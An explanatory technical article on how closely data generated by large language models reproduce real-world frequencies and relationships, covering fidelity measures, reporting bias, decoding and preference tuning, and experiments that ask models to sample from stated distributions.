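# Data generated by large language models: how well it matches real-world statistics and where it differs

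## What it means for generated data to match the real world

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. It can produce almost any kind of text, so people also use it to create data, such as patient records, customer messages, survey answers and test questions. These are called generated or synthetic data. Real data record actual people and events, or consist of texts that no model produced. Generated data cost little and can replace records that privacy rules make inaccessible. Developers use them to train and test other systems. How well that works depends largely on whether the generated examples match the frequencies and relationships found in the real world.

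Generated data can be "realistic" in many senses, as a hospital example illustrates. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to each write 1,000 records of patients with a broken hip. They gave the models summary statistics, such as averages, spreads and category shares, for 12 variables from 1,000 real Japanese records. They supplied no correlations but asked for clinically plausible relationships.

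Gemini's averages almost exactly matched those in the real records. The mean admission score on the Barthel Index, which rates how well a patient manages daily tasks from 0 to 100, was 15.9 in both datasets, though the median was 5 in the real records and 0 in Gemini's. Relationships between variables were less accurate. Real patients who stayed longer tended to receive more therapy, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 in Gemini's records, 0.41 in GPT's and 0.02 in Claude's. Each model produced only one dataset, so these numbers cannot rank the models, but they show that generated data can match real averages and still misrepresent which patients receive more therapy.

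### One record and a thousand records

A doctor can read a generated medical record and judge whether such a patient could exist. But judging a thousand records one at a time would not reveal that the dataset has far too many patients of one kind.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the race and sex of patients in 36,000 short cases written by two models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with published US figures for 18 medical conditions. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. The median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini. A check on the variety of the text would have found little wrong, because near-duplicates made up fewer than 0.1% of the pairs compared.

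Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may default to prototypical cases instead of representative ones, which would be enough to produce the error. If 60% of patients with some disease are women, a woman is the sensible choice for any single case, but making that choice a thousand times produces a file with no men. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that records can be plausible and diverse while the population frequencies are still wrong.

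Generated data can also have realistic averages but contain implausible individual records. In the hip-fracture study, Claude's averages were close to the real ones, but 24 of its 1,000 records exceeded a deliberately generous limit of nine units of therapy for each available day of the stay. No real record exceeded that limit.

### Events, texts and opinions

Suppose someone asks a model for 1,000 customer messages to a broadband company. The share of messages about outages could match how often outages happen, how often customers write about them, or how many customers would name outages as their main complaint if asked. These figures need not be the same.

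How often something appears in text differs from how often it happens, because people tend not to write down what is obvious. Linguists call this reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens constantly but is rarely mentioned. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Whether this bias is a defect depends on the data requested. A dataset of customer messages should contain what customers bother to write, but patient records should contain what happened to the patients.

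Generated data may instead be meant to match people's opinions. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A simulated survey should reproduce the 10% who said it is flat, though a geography textbook should not. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses questions from the television quiz *Family Feud*, where the target is the tally of 100 people's replies. For one question, the tally includes 49 for magazines, 43 for newspapers, 4 for road signs and 2 for billboards. A model that always replied "magazines" would give the best single answer but reproduce none of the spread.

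This last conflict is quite general, and Wagner and Abend illustrate it with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right in 70% of tosses, while guessing heads in a random 70% of tosses, which matches the coin's frequencies, is right in only 58%. Departing from the real frequencies can therefore make a system's answers correct more often, even if the system could reproduce those frequencies perfectly.

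### How a model produces a record

Developers usually build a language model in two stages (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, *Position*, 2025). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books, code and other text. A model with this training alone is a base model. In post-training, developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one. An instruction-tuned model should answer a question, whereas a base model may continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, because textbooks contain such passages. The tuning also tends to narrow the range of outputs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), outputs moved further from a requested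 distribution as the researchers applied more of the tuning to a base model.

Both kinds of model write by sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw. In the notation of *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), a token with score zᵢ has probability

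exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a temperature of T = 1, outputs are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Any other value raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one (*Ambient LLMs*, 2026). If a model gives "smoker" 20% and "non-smoker" 80%, the share of smokers drops to about 6% at T = 0.5 and rises to 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, every record describes a non-smoker.

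Changing the temperature cannot change which answer is more likely, which limits how well it can correct a model's output distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5 and found that none could move probability to outputs that the model ranked low. At the highest temperature, one of the models produced almost no valid outputs.

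### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

A marginal distribution gives how often one variable takes each of its values, such as the share of people who smoke. A conditional distribution gives these frequencies for a given value of another variable, such as the rate of illness among smokers. A joint distribution gives how often each combination of values occurs. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) treat these as increasingly detailed levels of knowledge. The joint distribution determines all the others, but knowing the marginals is not enough to work out the joint.

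In a hypothetical population, 20% of people smoke, and an illness affects 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, so 10% of the whole population fall ill. A model generates records in which 20% of people smoke, but smokers and non-smokers both have a 10% risk of the illness.

| Combination | Real share | Generated share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, ill | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Smoker, well | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
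| Non-smoker, ill | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Non-smoker, well | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Both marginals are exactly right, so comparing the two files one variable at a time would reveal no error, even though the relationship between smoking and illness is gone. Plečko and colleagues include this kind of predictor in their benchmark as a baseline that assigns the overall rate of an outcome to everybody. The language models did almost no better than this baseline.

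Comparing full joint distributions soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations, more than a file of 1,000 records can fill. Analysts therefore often compare variables one at a time and in pairs, two of the three levels of comparison that *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) distinguishes. But a file in which every pair matches can still show higher risk for the wrong combination of age, sex and smoking.

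### What the measures miss

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. In the smoking example it is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 2. Half the L1 distance is the total variation distance, here 0.08. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define it as the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. In this example, one would have to change at least 8% of the generated records to make their joint distribution match the real one.

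L1 is easy to interpret but gives little weight to the tail, meaning the rare values or cases. If a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 disappears from the generated data, the L1 distance grows by at most 0.002. L1 also ignores how far apart two values are, so recording a 70-year-old patient as 71 counts as much as recording them as 20. For ages or test scores, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the values would have to move to make the two distributions match.

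KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another. For real frequencies p and generated frequencies q, it is Σ p log(p/q), which equals zero only when the two are identical. The smoking example gives about 0.044 with natural logarithms. Swapping the real and generated distributions gives about 0.040, so anyone reporting the divergence has to state the direction. KL divergence is far more sensitive to the tail than L1, and arguably too sensitive. It is infinite if any value that occurs in reality, however rare, has zero probability in the generated data. A single diagnosis missing from a file of 1,000 records, perhaps by chance, therefore makes it infinite. Plečko and colleagues chose L1 partly for this reason. Values that occur only in the generated data add nothing to the sum directly and affect it only by taking probability away from real values.

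Other measures check coverage. Precision is the share of generated records that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real records that fall within the range of the generated ones. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, point out that both can be perfect even when the frequencies are very wrong. This can happen with the smoking data, because all four combinations occur in both files. Their version shrinks each range to the smallest region that holds a chosen fraction of the data, then repeats the comparison for every fraction. Only identical distributions score perfectly at every fraction. At any single fraction, such as 90%, the rarest tenth of the data counts as outliers, which may be the records that matter most to a researcher interested in rare diseases. Precision and recall also don't detect copying. A generator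 that repeats its training records can score perfectly on both, so Alaa and colleagues measure originality separately.

Coverage scores may be unreliable even as measures of coverage. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures, including the pair from Alaa and colleagues, on artificial data where the correct result was known. One check removed nine of ten clusters from the data, and another rounded a continuous quantity to whole numbers. Every measure failed many of the checks.

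A more practical approach is to use the data for a task. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed a check called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". The analyst trains a predictor only on generated data, tests it on unseen real records, and compares its score with that of a predictor trained on real data. They also considered the reverse, training on real data and testing on generated data, but it misses mode collapse, in which a model's outputs cluster around a few typical answers. The reverse test misses this because a good predictor will score very well even if the generated data is a thousand copies of one typical patient.

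Momosaki and colleagues applied the check to their hip-fracture records by predicting the Barthel score at discharge. A predictor trained on real records explained 26% of the variation in the scores. Predictors trained on GPT's and Gemini's records explained 17% and 15%, while one trained on Claude's records did slightly worse than guessing the average for everybody. Within Claude's own records, the same kind of predictor explained 63%, because it had learned a strong link between the amount of therapy and the discharge score that was almost absent among the real patients.

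The check covers only the chosen task, and its result depends heavily on how predictions are scored. In the smoking example, a predictor trained on the generated records gives smokers and non-smokers the same 10% risk. But if the analyst counts only correct yes-or-no predictions, this predictor and one trained on real data both predict "well" for everyone, since even a smoker is more likely to be well than ill. The generated data pass the check because both predictors are right 90% of the time.

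*Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that a measure has to fit how the data will be used. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations look only at performance on a later task and neglect the data themselves. Looking only at the data and neglecting their use is just as risky. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) examined statistical realism, the degree to which generated data reproduce the statistics of a real population. They asked whether realistic data also give accurate estimates of an intervention's effect, which researchers often want from simulated people. Realism does not guarantee this. An effect is a difference between two groups, so a simulation that is ten points too high in both groups gets the effect exactly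 right, while one that is two points too high in one group and two too low in the other misses it by four. Li and Ji simulated the answers of 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. When they chose the prompt whose simulated answers were closest to the real ones, the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

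## Why a language model could reproduce real frequencies, and what distorts them

The argument for expecting realistic frequencies begins with pre-training. Suppose that, wherever the training text describes a patient's smoking habits, the next word is "smoker" 20% of the time and "non-smoker" 80% of the time. The model gives "smoker" some probability q. Training adjusts the model to lower its average cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Here the loss is

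−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.500 at q = 0.2, rises to 0.545 at q = 0.1 and becomes infinite at q = 0. A model that always predicted "non-smoker" with certainty would be right 80% of the time and still have an infinite loss. Matching the frequencies minimizes this loss, although the same strategy lowers accuracy when guessing the flips of a biased coin.

The result holds for any number of possible words. As *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) writes it, the cross-entropy between the text's distribution p and the model's distribution q is

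H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals p. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) calls this a well-known property and adds that real training cannot realistically reach the optimum. A model that did reach it would also generate whole records at the right frequencies, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities.

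Text contains evidence of real frequencies. Statistical agencies publish many of these frequencies directly, and case reports, obituaries and forum posts describe individual events. Plečko and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that "humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions".

No real model reaches the optimum, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a limit on how much a small shortfall can distort the variety of outputs. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If three answers have real frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The model's collision probability differs from the real one by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), so a divergence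 of 0.01 keeps it between 0.36 and 0.56. This limit applies only to variety. A model that swapped the 0.6 and the 0.1 would get two of the three frequencies badly wrong and still have exactly the right collision probability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that pre-training produces sensible probabilities. The study sampled 50 answers per question from many models, in over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated. For example, on questions where the most common answer made up 70% of the samples, that answer was correct about 70% of the time. The paper's proposed explanation is that a simple adjustment could lower the loss of a systematically overconfident model, and training should already have found that adjustment. But calibration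 is a weaker property than matching a population. In the smoking example, a predictor that gives smokers and non-smokers the same 10% risk of illness is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of people overall fall ill, even though it misses the difference between the two groups.

At best, a perfectly trained model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, provided that nobody tunes it further or adjusts the sampling. A realistic set of 1,000 patients has to match the frequencies in the patient population, which can differ from those in the text.

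### Text is not the world

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) shows how large reporting bias can be by comparing US crash statistics for 2006 with counts of phrases such as "plane crash" in about a trillion words of web text. The last column is derived from the paper's figures.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
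| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the web text covers other years and countries, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large. Anyone who estimated risk from the text would think plane crashes are more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people mention what is unexpected or what they value, but leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm, so text doesn't exaggerate everything that is rare. Different genres, such as sports pages and business papers, also over-report different things. Selective reporting also distorts relationships between variables. Writers seldom mention that a Canadian was born in Canada, because readers assume it, but they do write "Egyptian-born Canadian". Among Canadians whose birthplace appears in text, the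 share born abroad will therefore be too high, even if the text mentions the right number of Canadians.

Another distortion comes from who writes the text. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) found that about 46% of the landslides in German news were in the Global North, compared with 14% and 24% in two international reference datasets. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media.

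It is less clear how much of this a model reproduces. The green bananas came from early, small models. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger ones on human colour judgments of 521 objects, which *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had collected. For objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in Google Books gave the right colour 44% of the time, and the small models did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, given five worked examples, reached 82% and 81%. One possible reason is that the model learns separate distributions for different contexts, such as "most bananas are" and "she ate the". If so, a model may state a real frequency correctly when asked, yet write stories or records in which things appear as often as they do in existing stories and records.

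People captioning a photo write "at the game today!" and don't count the spectators. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge web collection, described where objects were relative to each other. Such descriptions were also rare in training data that included captions written by a language model. Models trained on these kinds of data were poor at counting, negation and spatial relations, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this.

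The two results are compatible. People have written down the usual colour of a banana, but if nobody recorded how many people were in a particular photograph, a model can't learn the number from other text. Similarly, people are probably more likely to write down general facts about patients than the unremarkable details of individual patients.

Because of reporting bias, generated data should contain too much of what people find worth mentioning, and its frequencies should be closer to counts in text than to official statistics. A base model sampled at temperature 1 should show the same error, since neither tuning nor decoding causes it.

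### Too few examples of most combinations

Even a perfectly representative body of text would contain few people with any particular combination of age, sex, income, weight and illness. Plečko and colleagues set a classic statistical result against Altman's optimism. Suppose an analyst wants to learn how the average of one quantity depends on d others, and knows only that the relationship is smooth (differentiable). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that, with n records, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

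n^(−1/(2+d)).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2+d) times as many records, which is 8 times as many with one variable, 128 with five and 4,096 with ten. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

Stone's rate applies to the hardest relationships that fit the assumption. If age and smoking each add to a person's risk separately, far fewer records are enough, and a language model may well pick up such regularities. The evidence from Plečko and colleagues is inconclusive. The scores of the models they tested showed no clear decline as the number of conditioning variables went from two to five, but there were few tasks at each level. The theorem rules out a universal method for approximating any distribution from limited data, but it doesn't show that the distributions people care about can't be approximated.

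Rare values raise a related problem, which more training data can be slow to reduce. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) consider items whose frequency falls with their rank i as 1/i^α. Words in ordinary text follow this pattern with α close to 1. In a simplified model that reuses items from m training examples, the chance of generating an item that appeared only once in those examples shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). A thousand times more data makes this chance ten times smaller when α = 1.5, the value they measured for computer code, but cuts it by less than half when α = 1.1. The chance falls slowly because larger datasets also contain more rare items that appear only once.

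When data is limited, generated records should therefore reproduce the frequencies of single variables more accurately than relationships between pairs of variables, and those more accurately than combinations of three or more. Where there are too few examples, the model will probably fall back on something simpler, such as the overall rate.

It is harder to predict whether outputs will be too varied or too repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues average over many training runs and write the expected error in the collision probability as

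variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b,

where b is the average error in each answer's probability and "variance" refers to differences between runs. The variance and ‖b‖² can only make outputs more repetitive. The last term, the sum of each real probability times its error, can be negative and outweigh them, for instance when the model starts with its probability spread too evenly. Small models trained on artificial languages erred in both directions. When the researchers fine-tuned four language models on real survey answers, enough data brought the typical collision probability close to the human level in all four. Too little variety is therefore not an unavoidable result of next-token training.

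### Decoding

Changing the temperature alters the frequencies even if the model has learned them perfectly. At T = 0.5, sampling squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the rarest value loses almost four-fifths of its share.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. If S is the set that remains, a token in it with probability pᵢ now receives

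pᵢ / Σ_{j∈S} pⱼ,

and every other token receives zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the same frequencies become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. By L1 distance this is a smaller error than the one at T = 0.5 (0.20 against 0.37), but the KL divergence from the real frequencies is now infinite.

These distortions compound when a record has many fields. Suppose a patient has ten independent characteristics, each with a typical value that 80% of people share. About 11% of real patients are typical in all ten. At T = 0.5, the share with each typical value rises to 94%, and about 55% of generated patients are typical in all ten.

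Lowering the temperature can reverse the order of categories by frequency, even though it never changes the order of individual tokens, because temperature acts on tokens and a category may have several names. Suppose that at T = 1 a model describes patients as "woman" 30% of the time, "female" 30% and "man" 40%, so 60% of the patients are women. At T = 0.5 the share of women falls to 53%, and as the temperature approaches zero, every patient is a man.

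Developers accept these drawbacks because unadjusted sampling tends to go wrong over long texts. Each slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next one, and the errors accumulate. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models' output rises as a text gets longer, while the same models' loss on human text stays roughly constant. Larger models were hardly better on prose. Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to things people write. This adjustment presumably helps a short patient record less than a long story, though it reduces accuracy by a similar amount.

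Decoding at a temperature below 1, or with truncation, should make common values too common and rare ones too rare. For single-token answers, one can calculate the size of this error. It is the easiest of the distortions to test because it should disappear at temperature 1 with truncation switched off.

### Preference tuning

Post-training often includes a stage in which developers train the model towards responses with a high reward, a score meant to predict which response people would prefer. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, known as the reference model. For one prompt, the tuned model π should maximise

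J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a response, r(y) its reward, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it in leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z.

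Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero and π equals π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum with calculus. Like pre-training, this procedure matches a distribution, but its target is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) rather than the distribution of the text.

Suppose raters like familiar text, so that the reward contains a bonus for responses the reference model already finds likely: r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y), where r_true is the real quality of the response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, who propose this formula, call the preference typicality bias and found it in human ratings. Because exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β), the optimum becomes

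π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good responses, so it cancels out among them. If α = β, the reference probabilities are squared, as they are at temperature 0.5. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, even though the temperature is set to 1.

The problem can arise without typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty carries the reference model's biases into the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model already gives A 60% of the time. Under the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4). With the penalty's weight β set to 1, tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of 1.5 by another 1.5, which counts the same majority twice and raises A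 to 69%. The result would be 60% only if the reference model had started at 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it does, because exp(r/β) is never zero and so every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that common settings concentrate the target distribution on a narrow set of responses. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.01. A response with odds of one in 22,000 will probably not appear in a file of 1,000 records. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that when two responses earn the same reward, tuning keeps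 their relative odds the same as in the reference model, so a good answer that started out rare stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one.

The evidence that tuning distorts probabilities is fairly strong for questions with a right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences, which was clearly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that instruction tuning and learning from human feedback harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. But Plečko and colleagues found little overall difference between base and instruction-tuned models in how well their probabilities matched population statistics. Tuning may therefore explain much of the missing variety, but not why a model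 has the wrong population rates to begin with.

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model, both at temperature 1, separates the effect of tuning from that of decoding. Preference tuning should make the tuned model's outputs more concentrated, especially where many answers are equally good. If sharpening were the only fault and α equalled β, setting the temperature to 2 would restore the frequencies of single-token answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, raising the temperature did not bring back low-ranked outputs, which suggests that the ranking itself is often wrong.

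### The request itself

A prompt changes which distribution the model should reproduce. In textbooks, the words "for example, a patient with" usually introduce a classic case, chosen to teach something. A flawless model of text would therefore produce too many classic cases when asked for "an example patient". Perfect training and unadjusted sampling would not remove this error, which comes from treating the distribution of examples as the distribution of patients. This may partly explain why Docking and colleagues found so many prototypical patients.

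Asking for many records at once changes the target again. Separate requests produce independent draws, but in a list each record depends on those before it:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ) = P(y₁) P(y₂ | y₁) … P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

A model may copy the pattern of its first few records in later ones, or it may avoid repeating itself because people usually avoid repetition when they write lists. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with mode collapse tends to answer a request for a list with an even spread of related items. Such a list is wrong whenever the real frequencies are uneven, even though it looks diverse.

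Copying also makes a dataset less informative than the same number of independent records. If the average correlation between records is ρ, the variance of an estimated share is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent records. With 1,000 records and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the dataset is as informative as roughly 91 independent records. Avoiding repetition reduces this variance. A list of 100 simulated coin tosses might contain exactly 50 heads every time, which gets the average right but removes the variation that real samples have.

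If the wording or format of the request causes the distortion, rewording the prompt without changing the population it describes should shift the frequencies. Records from one long list should also differ statistically from the same number of records requested separately. Checking this requires several long lists, to measure whether the shares vary too much or too little between them.

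## Experiments that ask models to sample from a known distribution

If a file of generated patients contains too many smokers, the model may not have learned how common smoking is, or it may have learned the rate but failed to reproduce it. Researchers can separate these causes by asking for output that requires no facts about the world, such as a fair coin flip, a uniformly random number, or a choice between A and B with stated probabilities. The prompt then determines the correct frequencies, and any departure larger than chance comes from the model, its settings or the wording of the request.

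### Testing 100 coin flips

Suppose a researcher asks a model for one fair coin flip in each of 100 separate conversations and gets 62 heads. The chi-square test compares these counts with the 50 heads and 50 tails that a fair coin gives on average:

χ² = (62 − 50)²/50 + (38 − 50)²/50 = 5.76.

A fair coin produces a value at least this large about 1.6% of the time. A researcher who rejects only results with a probability below 1% would accept the model, as they would for any count from 38 to 62 heads in 100 flips. This test is lenient, because a coin that lands heads 55% of the time would pass it about 93% of the time. With 1,000 flips, the same coin would fail nearly three times in four. Pass rates from experiments with different sample sizes or thresholds are therefore not comparable.

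The test also ignores order, so a model that strictly alternated heads and tails would get a perfect score of zero. For continuous quantities, researchers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead. It compares the share of values below each possible cut-off in two samples and uses the largest gap.

### One answer per request

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* includes a simple version of the experiment, with 200 separate calls per task to GPT-4o at temperature 1. Asked to flip a coin, the model answered heads in 85% of calls, which gives a chi-square value of 98 against an even split. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and from 1 to 100 it answered 42 in 78%. When the researchers ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Even with a stated target of 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A all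 200 times, and when the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B.

The outcomes a model favours depend on the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models, when asked to flip a coin, gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but almost always gave the same side in another.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) extended the test to 448 tasks, including named distributions, word problems, shuffled lists and short programs whose random output the model had to imitate. Each model was queried 100 times per task and passed unless the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value below 0.0001, a very lenient threshold. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6% of the tasks, compared with 23.9% for GPT-4o, 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An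 ordinary random number generator in Python passed all of them. When judged on only two answers per task, Claude passed 97.8%, because two plausible values are rarely enough to reveal a mismatch with the distribution.

Greater general ability does not seem to fix the problem. Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, scored higher than GPT-5.4. Letting four models reason before answering raised their pass rates by at most 3.5 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3.5 35B, listed a wide range of candidate values in its reasoning but kept giving the same final answer.

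Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lifted Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code tasks from about 35% to 40%. But temperature cannot do much when a model is almost certain. On some of GPT-4o's tasks, the logarithm of the odds between its first and second choices was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Turning these into 70/30 odds would take a temperature of

14 / log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 16.5,

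and the highest setting OpenAI allows is 2.

Models match some target distributions much more easily than others. GPT-4o followed the instruction "always output 5" perfectly, and in the multimodal experiments most models spread their answers almost evenly over the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next-token distribution. They had more success with nearly certain and nearly uniform targets than with those in between. This is a problem for generated data because variables such as diagnosis, occupation and ethnicity mostly fall in between.

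### Base models and tuned models

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with tuned versions on random numbers, creative writing and games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The base models did better on all of these tasks. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on them.

An experiment similar to the GPT-4o ones measured the total variation distance between open models' outputs and five stated target distributions. The average distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for the tuned version. From base to tuned, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed by a wide margin on both targets that gave five options unequal probabilities.

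Preference tuning explains only part of this. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The gap is also large for Mistral, whose developers describe a process without a preference stage. Further training by itself does not seem to worsen sampling, since a version of Qwen trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not on instructions, sampled slightly better than the base model.

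In UnpredictaBench, Abaskohi and colleagues write that tuning slightly raised the pass rates of three small models, but their figures don't fully support this. The tuned Qwen3.5 2B passed 13.3% of the text and code tasks combined, while the base model's listed score is 16.6%. The one clear disadvantage of base models is that they more often produce values outside the permitted range.

### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

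Tuned models can often state a distribution they cannot sample from. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on several families of distributions. For five of these families, the model named the right family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets. Its samples were still far off, with a median total variation distance between 0.37 and 0.82 after subtracting the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger models did no better.

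GPT-4o also came much closer to the target distribution when asked to write out the probabilities, or a list of examples, than when asked for one draw at a time. The average distance from the target was 0.03 in the first case. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the eight prompts that asked for single draws, some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The 0.03 is not very impressive, because the prompt gave the proportions and the model only needed to repeat them.

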